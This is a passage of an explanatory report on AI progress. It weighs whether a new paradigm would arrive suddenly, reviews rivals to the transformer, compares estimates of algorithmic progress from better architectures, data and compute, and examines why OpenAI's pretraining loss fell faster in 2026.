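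Greenblatt put the chance of an extreme version of Byrnes's scenario at about 3%. In that version, a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He saw about a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, there would be a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress. If AGI, or at least full automation of AI research, came before 2035, he thought it about 65% likely that language models would be the main route to it. He made these guesses in 2025 and called them unstable.

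Byrnes has a good case that an undiscovered learning algorithm exists, since every human brain runs one. His case that it will arrive suddenly is much weaker, because it requires that the algorithm needs little computing power from the start, that imitation can't help it, and that almost all the difficulty comes before the first impressive result. Greenblatt's argument requires only that early versions are clumsy and expensive, as they ordinarily are with a new technology.

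### A new paradigm that arrives on schedule

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts for the sake of argument that language models will not reach AGI. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he estimates how long the replacement might take with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for guessing how long something will last from how long it has lasted already. If a years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting more than t further years is

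a/(a + t)

The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so the rule gives a 50% chance of an equally important idea within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Counting from the start of modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, gives a 25% chance within about five years. The rule is crude and uses no information about AI research, but it shows why "we need a new paradigm" is a poor reason to assume that AGI is far away.

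Alexander also doubts that the change would look sudden. As long as language models keep improving with scale, companies have little reason to risk money on anything else. If the improvement stopped, they would try the ideas they already had and devote their existing data centres to whichever one worked. He thinks progress would most likely continue from where language models left off, at about the same rate. If he is right, the companies with the most compute would still control a new paradigm.

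### What happened to the transformer's rivals

Researchers have tried many alternatives to today's language models, and the results give some idea of how new designs arrive.

State-space models are designed to avoid the transformer's main inefficiency. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation attention needs. A state-space model instead keeps a fixed-size summary of the text and updates it with every token. In December 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao presented Mamba, whose largest version had about three billion parameters and matched transformers twice its size. Nvidia then compared models with eight billion parameters, trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Pure Mamba models were worse than transformers at copying exact details from earlier in a text, such as a number from a phone book. A hybrid in which 7% of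 the layers used attention beat the ordinary transformer on all twelve standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points.

Nvidia's comparison took about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule, over 5,000 times less than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, and results at that size do not always hold at larger scales. The Chinese company MiniMax built its M1 model mostly from a form of attention that needs less compute, then returned to full attention for M2 in October 2025. Its engineers said that the M1 design had looked fine on common benchmarks but showed weaknesses in multi-step reasoning at larger scale. Other developers still use similar designs. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, from February 2026, uses a less compute-intensive mechanism related to state-space models in three of every four layers and full attention in the fourth. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models also combine Mamba with attention. Developers of serious open-weight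 models have therefore adopted this idea, but as a part of the transformer and mainly to save money.

Another rival is text diffusion, which fills in a whole text over several rounds. LLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter model from early 2025, scored 65.9% on the MMLU exam, against 65.4% for Meta's Llama 3 of the same size. Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion wrote almost 1,500 tokens a second and roughly matched a small Gemini model at programming, but scored only 40% on a set of hard science questions, against 57% for the Gemini model. LLaDA still uses a transformer as its network and still learns from human text, so it is far from the new kind of AI that Byrnes or LeCun has in mind.

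Small recursive reasoners come closer to getting strong results from little hardware. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only seven million parameters and repeatedly revises its answer. She tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few coloured grids. It scored 45% on the first version and 8% on the harder second version, ahead of much larger language models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it can solve only the kinds of puzzle it was trained on, and can't hold a conversation or write a program. Two months later OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54% on the harder version.

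The organisation behind ARC-AGI had also examined an earlier model of this kind, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, and found that an ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well. Most of the benefit came from revising answers repeatedly and from the training method, while the brain-inspired hierarchical structure added little.

World models differ most from language models and are the hardest to compare with them. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group released in June 2025, has 1.2 billion parameters and learned from more than a million hours of video. After training on only 62 more hours of robot recordings, it could plan a robot arm's movements and pick up and place unfamiliar objects in new surroundings 65% to 80% of the time. This is progress on the weakness LeCun describes, but it does not yet show that a world model can reason about law or write software, and leading chatbots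 still rely on next-token prediction.

Overall, this record fits Greenblatt's and Alexander's views better than Byrnes's. Companies tested promising ideas from small models at larger sizes and adopted the useful parts. Byrnes could fairly reply that most of these rivals are variations on present methods, and that the algorithm he fears would still look like a toy today.

### What is public about the best models

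Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see its architecture. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, for example, is a transformer with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion of them for each token. It has a mixture-of-experts design, which divides parts of the network into many sections and sends each token through only a few of them. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have the same basic structure.

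Much less is known about the strongest closed models. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data, and architecture beyond the word "transformer", citing competition and safety. Anthropic does not publish the size or layout of its Claude models. Google has said a little more, describing Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, as a mixture-of-experts transformer.

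The best models of 2026 are therefore probably, but not certainly, still recognisable transformers. A company that found a better architecture would have strong commercial reasons to keep it secret. OpenAI has not said publicly which methods have made its loss fall much faster since early 2026, and outsiders can't tell from the loss curve whether a new architecture is one of them. This secrecy also weakens any claim that alternative architectures have failed, because the largest tests of them may never have been published.

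### How the results of 2026 bear on the two claims

Results in mathematics count against the strongest version of the claim that language models will stall. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, seventeen months after Byrnes used it as his example of an unsolved problem. The example still supports his point that an idea can stay hidden for a long time, since the proof took more than 160 years to find. But he also predicted that language models would remain research tools like search engines or programming libraries. That is hard to reconcile with their recent record in mathematics, or with METR's estimate that AI is responsible for most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress.

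LeCun can reply that he has always made an exception for mathematics and programming. Byrnes, writing before the Riemann proof, gave a different answer. He notes that AlphaZero went beyond centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in training runs of up to 72 hours, whereas mathematicians could understand an AI result on the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, with concepts they already had. He still believes that people have a way of "figuring things out" over long periods that language models will never have, but admits that he finds it difficult to turn this into concrete predictions about what the models won't do. Almost no result could disprove a claim like that, so it is a poor basis for policy.

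A narrower doubt about what language models can do is still reasonable. In the study by Kapoor and colleagues, the expert reviewers who rejected AI-written research papers found the kind of weakness that Sutskever's view would predict, and no language model has founded and run a billion-dollar company on its own. But whether one ever does matters less for safety than it seems, because a model that can break into Firefox is already dangerous. Byrnes himself only leans towards "no" on whether future language models could wipe out humanity.

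The year's results are much weaker evidence on whether a new kind of AI would arrive suddenly. Byrnes expects the new system to look irrelevant until shortly before it becomes superhuman, so he would not expect to see an impressive rival yet. He also gave a range of 5 to 25 years, and only one and a half have passed. A small system that was trained cheaply and without much human text, yet matched language models across many unrelated tasks, would be clear evidence for his view. No published rival comes close to doing this.

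An AI company is now more likely to be the first to find such an algorithm. In 2025 Greenblatt treated the scale of investment in AI as modest evidence for gradual progress, because the sudden-arrival view gave no reason to expect so much investment. Companies now also have language models that can help with research, and enough chips to test far more ideas than a small group could, so one of them might find the algorithm sooner than Byrnes expected. That company would already be running the hardware to scale it up.

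## How much past progress came from new architectures, better data and more compute?

Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to arrive suddenly, partly because he thinks better learning algorithms added little to language models once researchers had the transformer. Others estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold every year, or even sixtyfold. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things.

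In most accounts, more compute was the largest source of progress. The transformer was by far the most important architectural change, and its advantage over older networks grew as developers used more compute. Since then, better data has probably done more than better architectures to reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, at least on the benchmarks researchers have tried.

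### Comparing a better method with more compute

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times more compute the old method needs to match it. The gain may vary with scale, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new method needs C/f(C).

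A method is scale-independent if f stays the same at every scale, and scale-dependent if f changes. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that researchers can measure a scale-independent improvement with one test at any size, but have to test a scale-dependent one at many sizes.

A made-up example shows how much the gain from a new method can depend on the amount of compute, C. Suppose the loss above its floor falls in proportion to C^−0.05 under an old method and C^−0.06 under a new one, and the two methods do equally well at 10¹⁵ FLOP. Increasing compute 100,000-fold, to 10²⁰ FLOP, multiplies the new method's remaining loss by 10^−0.3, which roughly halves it. The old method needs a million-fold increase for the same reduction, because 0.05 × 6 and 0.06 × 5 both equal 0.3. The new method at 10²⁰ FLOP therefore matches the old one at 10²¹, a tenfold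 gain. At 10²⁵ FLOP, it matches the old one at 10²⁷, a hundredfold gain.

A comparison of the two methods only at 10¹⁵ FLOP would show no difference. At smaller scales the new method would look worse, since at 10¹⁰ FLOP it performs only as well as the old one does at 10⁹.

The example also shows why nobody can divide past progress neatly between compute and methods. Suppose a developer starts with the old method at 10¹⁵ FLOP and ends with the new method at 10²⁵. If the developer adds the compute first, changing the method is worth a factor of 100. If the developer changes the method first, the change brings no gain at the time, and all the improvement seems to come from compute. Researchers can average over the possible orders using the Shapley value, a technique from game theory. But that average is a convention for dividing credit, and does not show what would have happened without the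 new method or without the extra compute.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

Most discussions start from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, including each one's size, amount of training data, publication date and loss on standard collections of text. It adds time to the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, so that parameters and tokens count for a little more every year, as if better methods made them more effective.

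In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is a fall of about 2.8-fold a year. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total reduction of about 22,000-fold, though later papers often give that figure for 2012 to 2023.

Even on this estimate, compute contributed more, since the compute that developers actually used grew about a million-fold over the same period. When Ho and colleagues applied the Shapley method, larger models and datasets accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement and better methods for 5% to 40%. The share from better methods also shrank, from about 41% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM to only about 7% between an early transformer and GPT-3. Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with an interval from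 3.3 to 45.7.

The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues found no saving as large as 10,000-fold between any two models in their data. Better methods and bigger budgets also arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. The formula can't be used to distinguish better data from better use of the same data.

The researcher Parker Whitfill found another problem. The formula assumes that all developers at a given time have equally good methods. If the developers with the most compute also had the best methods, or the worst, the estimate would be wrong. In an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, calls this objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and concedes that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than his paper estimated.

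### The transformer and the Chinchilla correction

If methods improved 22,000-fold, researchers should be able to name the improvements. Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tried to do this with ablation experiments. They swapped one part of a model for an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed.

In experiments on a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, a newer formula for the output of each unit cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A newer way of telling the model the order of the words cut it by a factor of 1.44, and moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range cut it by a factor of 1.87. Newer schedules for how quickly the model learns at each stage of training made less than 5% difference.

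The combined saving is smaller than the product of the individual savings. When Gundlach and colleagues put back four older parts at once, multiplying the separate results gave a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was 1.33-fold. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern transformer, multiplying gives a 21.7-fold gain, but the combined gain was 7.9-fold. They compare this to putting the engine of a Model T into a modern car. The old engine may run worse there than in the car it was built for, so testing parts one at a time exaggerates what each new part contributes.

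They then included estimates from other papers for changes they had not tested: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Together with the changes they had tested, this gave a total gain of about 76-fold, far less than 22,000-fold.

Most of the missing gains appeared when the researchers varied the compute. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to the loss above its floor. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. Using the same arithmetic as in the made-up example, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. A transformer with the four older parts had an exponent of 0.089, so nearly all of the difference came with the original design rather than later refinements.

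The other scale-dependent change was the switch from the training recipe of Kaplan and colleagues to the Chinchilla recipe of Hoffmann and colleagues. The older recipe puts most of any extra compute into a bigger model. Given 100 times the compute, it makes the model about 29 times larger but uses only about 3.5 times as much data. The Chinchilla recipe increases both by similar factors, so the older recipe's mistake wastes a larger share of compute as compute grows. According to Forethought, the two recipes are about equally efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP, and the newer one is ten or more times as efficient at the frontier.

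Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the trend level for notable models in 2023, although GPT-4 used far more. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to early transformers increases efficiency 352-fold, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. Because these factors multiply, the researchers calculate each one's share from its logarithm. The transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and the transformer and Chinchilla correction, the two changes whose effects depend on scale, together account for 88%. These numbers come from the current version of the paper. Summaries of an earlier version give larger totals, such as Forethought's 21,400-fold, which also assumes the higher compute level of 2025.

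The weakness of this study is that its models were small. All had fewer than 30 million parameters, and by the 6ND rule the largest run took only about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The researchers had to extrapolate their curves to more than 60,000 times as much compute, so a small error in the slopes would greatly change the result. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold, respectively. Hardly anyone has tried to scale up LSTMs, so better settings for them might also narrow the gap.

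We can be more confident that the transformer's advantage grows with scale than in any estimate of its size. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models that also found a steeper scaling curve for transformers, but another study, on machine translation, found little difference between architectures. In his essay, Ho criticises the long extrapolation but accepts that scale-dependence explains much of what his own study measured.

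The factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs may also be too low. Forethought cites one paper that puts the gain at 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and another at 20-fold at 10²⁰. In both, the gain grows with compute. If either is right, architecture has contributed more since 2018 than Gundlach and colleagues or Byrnes allow, again mainly for developers who train large models.

### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues couldn't test datasets in the same way. A model's loss on a text depends partly on how closely the text resembles its training data, so comparing losses would favour whichever dataset was more like the test text. Researchers usually have to compare datasets using benchmarks instead.

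Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from data. His example was Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of artificial text on mathematics and programming, and from multiple-choice questions like those on the benchmarks. Millidge compared Qwen3 to a child whose parents have spent years preparing them for one exam. He admitted that he had no detailed evidence and proposed testing his claim by training old and new model designs on old and new data.

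Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public dataset. The recipes covered the architecture, the training algorithm and its settings, and ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The oldest dataset contained about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest came from a much larger part of the web, filtered by a program that predicts which pages will improve a model. They trained models using combinations of these recipes and datasets, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and gave them ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

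At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements gave a 12.0-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better model recipes. The two gains hardly affected each other. The sum of a score for the data and a score for the recipe explains 88% of the variation in results. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

All of the recipes were for transformers, so the experiment leaves out the largest architectural change, the transformer itself. Its result for models is close to that of Gundlach and colleagues, who found that small improvements in the years after the transformer added up to little.

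Patel and Han warn against concluding that research on models was unimportant, because much of it made larger amounts of compute usable. As models grow, the corrections made during training can explode or vanish, memory can run out, and a run can become too slow to finish. A method that prevents such a failure may save no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP and still be essential at 10²⁵. They cite *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), which argues against seeing this research as a search for small changes that lower the loss.

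They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models. A small model has little room for useless text, but a large one can learn from bad pages as well as good ones. Strict filtering leaves less text, so the developer has to repeat it many times, which can do more harm than training on the bad pages. According to Forethought's summary, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that filtering helps when compute is low, but that with enough compute, no filtering works best. If so, the gain from filtering would also depend on scale, but it would shrink as compute grows.

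The choice of training data still matters well above the scale Patel and Han tested. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports runs by Nvidia that each trained a model with eight billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Each run used about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, nearly 5,000 times as much as Patel and Han's largest runs. The average score over ten tasks was 60.1 with the best of three modern datasets and 53.2 with the worst. This difference was larger than the benefit of the new architectural component that the paper proposes.

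The best of those datasets includes text that another model has rewritten in different ways. The paper describes an earlier experiment that may explain why this helps. A model often couldn't answer a question about a fact it had seen 100 times in the same words, but it could once it had seen the fact worded in different ways. Rewriting does more than remove bad text, so it may still help at scales where filtering no longer does. Nobody has published a test of that at the size of a frontier model. Nvidia's runs used roughly a twenty-thousandth of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra.

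### Byrnes's breakdown

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes divides the improvements into five categories. The first, changes to the learning algorithm itself, is the one behind his figure of less than tenfold since 2018, which works out at about 30% a year. The other categories are:

- techniques that let a model handle long texts, which he considers very important but can't quantify
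- adjustments that make a particular model run well on particular hardware
- better data, including answers written by paid experts and text produced by stronger models
- changes such as reinforcement learning, which give models new abilities and are hard to express as a saving in compute

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that better methods were worth about a factor of four a year. Byrnes thinks some high estimates of algorithmic progress count the hardware adjustments twice. He imagines a company that uses 60% of its chips' capacity. When it buys more chips, communication between them slows everything down, and the figure falls to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. They may see this as a 1.5-fold improvement in their methods, but an outsider would see the same efficiency as before on more chips. Anyone who adds the engineers' gain to the growth in compute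 has counted it twice. The gains from these adjustments are also limited, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip.

Byrnes checked his breakdown against nanochat, a small open model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, almost 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, hardware adjustments for 2.5 and better data for 8, which multiply to 600.

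He chose those four numbers to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. He also says he has never trained a language model and is far from an expert. But his estimates resemble what Patel and Han measured seven months later. They found a factor of 12.0 for data and 3.7 for models, compared with his guesses of 8 and 5.

### How quickly cheaper models catch up

Estimates are much higher when they measure how soon others can reach an existing level of ability with less compute. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher calls this catch-up progress and distinguishes it from frontier progress, which is the improvement that better methods bring to the best models for a given amount of compute.

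Scher compared models from 2023 to 2025 using estimates of their training compute and their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, he fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold a year by the median of these lines, and almost 60-fold by an average that gives more weight to the lines he trusts most. His overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

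As a check, he compared two Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one took about a tenth of the compute and did better on the benchmarks.

A commenter on Scher's post objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look efficient by comparison. When Scher repeated the calculation without those two models, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter then withdrew the claim that the two models were the main cause.

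The critic's other objections are harder to answer. The separate lines range from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, which suggests that the method is unreliable. Newer models have also been trained on more material like the benchmarks, possibly including some of the questions. Reasoning models use extra compute every time they answer, which a count of training compute leaves out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out a week after Grok 3 and reached about the same level with much less compute, and Scher himself says that one week's research can't explain the difference.

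Scher and the critic disagreed less than this suggests. Scher forecast that matching a certain DeepSeek model would take 20 times less compute a year later, and the critic forecast about 13 times less. The critic also agreed that threefold a year is too low an estimate for catch-up. They differed mainly on how much of the fall in compute to call algorithmic progress.

Some of it comes from earlier developers' compute. A newcomer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, as with DistilBERT, and the count then includes only the small model's training compute. Catch-up is therefore the right measure of how quickly others can copy an ability, and so of how long a compute cap would keep it from them, but it is a poor measure of how fast the leading companies can improve with no stronger model to learn from.

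### Why the estimates disagree

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. From this they estimate that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by about 6-fold a year, a middle figure. The estimate ranges from 2-fold to 50-fold depending on which family of models they use to work out the effect of compute. Scher points out that this crucial step relies on only 12 Llama models.

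| Estimate | What it compares | Fall in compute needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Learning algorithms since 2018, without the transformer or the Chinchilla correction | at most about 1.3-fold |
| Patel and Han | Scores on ten easy tests at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019 to 2025 | 1.9-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss in small experiments, extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss of published models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8-fold |
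| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on 38 benchmarks | 6-fold |
| Scher | Least compute used to reach a given score, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

Much of the disagreement comes from whether researchers measure progress by loss or by benchmarks. A developer who adds thousands of exam-style questions to the training data may greatly raise a model's exam scores without improving its predictions of Wikipedia articles. Better data could therefore explain most of the recent progress on benchmarks but only a little of the 22,000-fold figure, which Ho and colleagues calculated from loss. For the same reason, Patel and Han's result does not contradict Gundlach and colleagues' result.

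Estimates of progress also depend on which older model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models that use more compute each year but no new methods. The models seem to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. They are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero. Someone who measures only against LSTMs could mistake the growing benefit of a 2017 discovery for a steady supply of new ones. For the same reason, we can't use a historical rate alone to predict how fast methods would improve if compute stood still.

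Ho's own best guess in the Epoch AI essay is that efficiency improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. He finds it hard to believe that new algorithms alone could produce such a rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10-fold a year would make the newer model nearly a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. He concludes that better data and scale-dependence are both important, but isn't sure that either fully explains the numbers.

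His guess is meant to include post-training, which most of the measurements barely cover. Companies rarely publish how much compute they spend on reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't calculate how quickly those methods are improving. Ho cites an estimate that the first reasoning models were worth about a 10-fold increase in training compute on some science and mathematics benchmarks. That is almost three times the gain that Patel and Han found from six years of better model recipes.

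## What caused the faster progress since 2024?

From late 2024 to the end of 2025, models' test scores rose quickly while OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved. In 2026 the loss began to fall several times faster, but the rise in scores across the industry sped up much less. Reinforcement learning and the longer answers it made useful explain most of the earlier rise in scores. Researchers disagree about what made the loss fall in 2026, and companies don't publish most of the figures that could settle the question.

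### Higher scores at the same loss

Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If these are scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where models without reasoning improve by about 6 points a year, the 22-point difference equals more than three and a half years of progress at that rate. OpenAI released the two models less than a year apart.

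Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), Kaplan wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic greatly increased capabilities but hardly changed the loss. overfeed.news reports that OpenAI found that letting a model write out its reasoning does not reduce its loss either. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply that knowledge.

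In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated by fitting eight kinds of curve to past results on four measures of ability and checking how well each curve predicted the next six months. Three of the measures had clearly sped up: a combined score on mathematics benchmarks, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Two straight lines fitted these measures best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

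The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions. If models had become generally more intelligent, WeirdML scores should have risen faster too. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

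The timing also doesn't fully match the release of reasoning models. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that growth in the capabilities index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, five months after the first speedup. The scores are noisy, so this gap may mean little, but something else may have contributed too. The two measures also provide limited confirmation of each other, because both rely heavily on programming and other checkable tasks that companies train their models to do.

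### More training or longer answers?

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers at the same length, or teach the model to make good use of much longer ones. Toby Ord tried to separate the two effects in October 2025. In an early comparison between a base model and a reasoning model, he found that training gave a noticeable improvement at a fixed length. The reasoning model also wrote about 30 times as much before answering, and the extra length gave a much larger improvement.

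Ord looked at OpenAI's charts of how its reasoning model o1 scored on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for school students. Using 100 times as much compute to answer the questions raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in compute added about half as many points when it went to reinforcement learning, so it would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times as much compute to answer the questions.

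Companies had used so little reinforcement learning before that they could still scale it up without adding much to total training compute. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase between o1 and o3 raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute used for pretraining. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, as it seemed to with xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord concluded that companies had nearly exhausted the gains that reinforcement learning could bring for little extra compute, and that progress from adding compute would be slower than many people expected.

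Ord's evidence was weak because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the charts, which covered only one kind of problem. The slowdown he forecast has not happened. Between August 2025 and November 2026, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 19 points a year, faster than the average since reasoning models appeared. But Ord may still be right about reinforcement learning, because his forecast also assumed that pretraining had stalled, and it started to improve again in 2026.

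Reasoning models show that a new training method can speed up progress without a new architecture or, at first, a much larger training run. Compute is no less important, because much of the gain requires extra compute each time someone uses the model.

Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that about half the recent progress in the best open-weight reasoning models (95% interval 35% to 75%) came from something other than a lower pretraining loss. He collected 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured the loss of the base model behind each, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's capability score from that loss and the release date. For a given loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year. Progress that doesn't depend on a lower loss limits how far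 a cap on loss could slow AI down. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

### OpenAI's loss in 2026

OpenAI's record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unpublished sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and by November 2026 OpenAI had reached about 0.76. This means the typical probability a model assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

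Cotra and Denain of METR fitted two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take OpenAI almost seven years at the old rate and less than one at the new rate. According to Techkoll, other ways of fitting the trend make the new rate four to ten times the old one.

Part of the contrast may come from OpenAI's measurement method. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the company did not correct for the new tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. Progress before 2026 would then look slower than it was. Ord has also objected that recent models train more heavily on code, which is what OpenAI tests them on.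 That is less worrying because Ivanov's estimate barely changed when he measured loss on web text instead of code.

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December 2026, but it used different test data, so its numbers are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This suggests that OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration looks so large in good part because its earlier progress was slow, and that it is not typical of the industry.

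METR's researchers were puzzled that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. In a lightly reviewed note of 5 December, three of them suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. OpenAI's models could have improved mainly in this way before 2026 and mainly through pretraining afterwards, while their scores rose at a steady pace. METR presents this as a hypothesis. If it is right, pretraining became the main source of these models' progress at about the time Ord expected reinforcement learning to become expensive.

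### Why did the loss fall so quickly?

More compute could explain a large part of it. GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 47 times as much compute as GPT-4. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls 11% for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the extra compute would lower the loss from 0.91 to about 0.75 with no improvement in methods. This is only a rough check, because the rule comes from web text rather than OpenAI's code, and the compute figure is an outside estimate. OpenAI's methods have surely improved since GPT-4 as well, so the calculation probably overstates the effect of compute. It also doesn't explain why the loss fell mostly in one year instead of gradually over three.

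Better algorithms and data are the obvious alternative explanation. Patel and Han found large gains from data in small models, and changing the mix of training text can lower the loss on code without more compute. But such improvements usually arrive a few at a time, so they would explain a sudden break in February 2026 only if OpenAI had made an unusually important discovery or introduced many improvements at once.

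*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong forum user gw, proposes that OpenAI's faster progress came from ordinary human research and a growing supply of chips. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years before Spud, a model from about March 2026, while its chip supply grew. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. In gw's account, the company solved its pretraining problems, applied those two years of research, and then used its spare compute for a few larger runs in quick succession. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is enough time for this if a large run takes three or four months. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the explanation that others should be judged against, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

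GPT-4.5's low loss gives some support to gw's account. The loss of OpenAI's models fell with this larger model in early 2025 and then rose with later models, so part of the fall in 2026 only reversed that rise.

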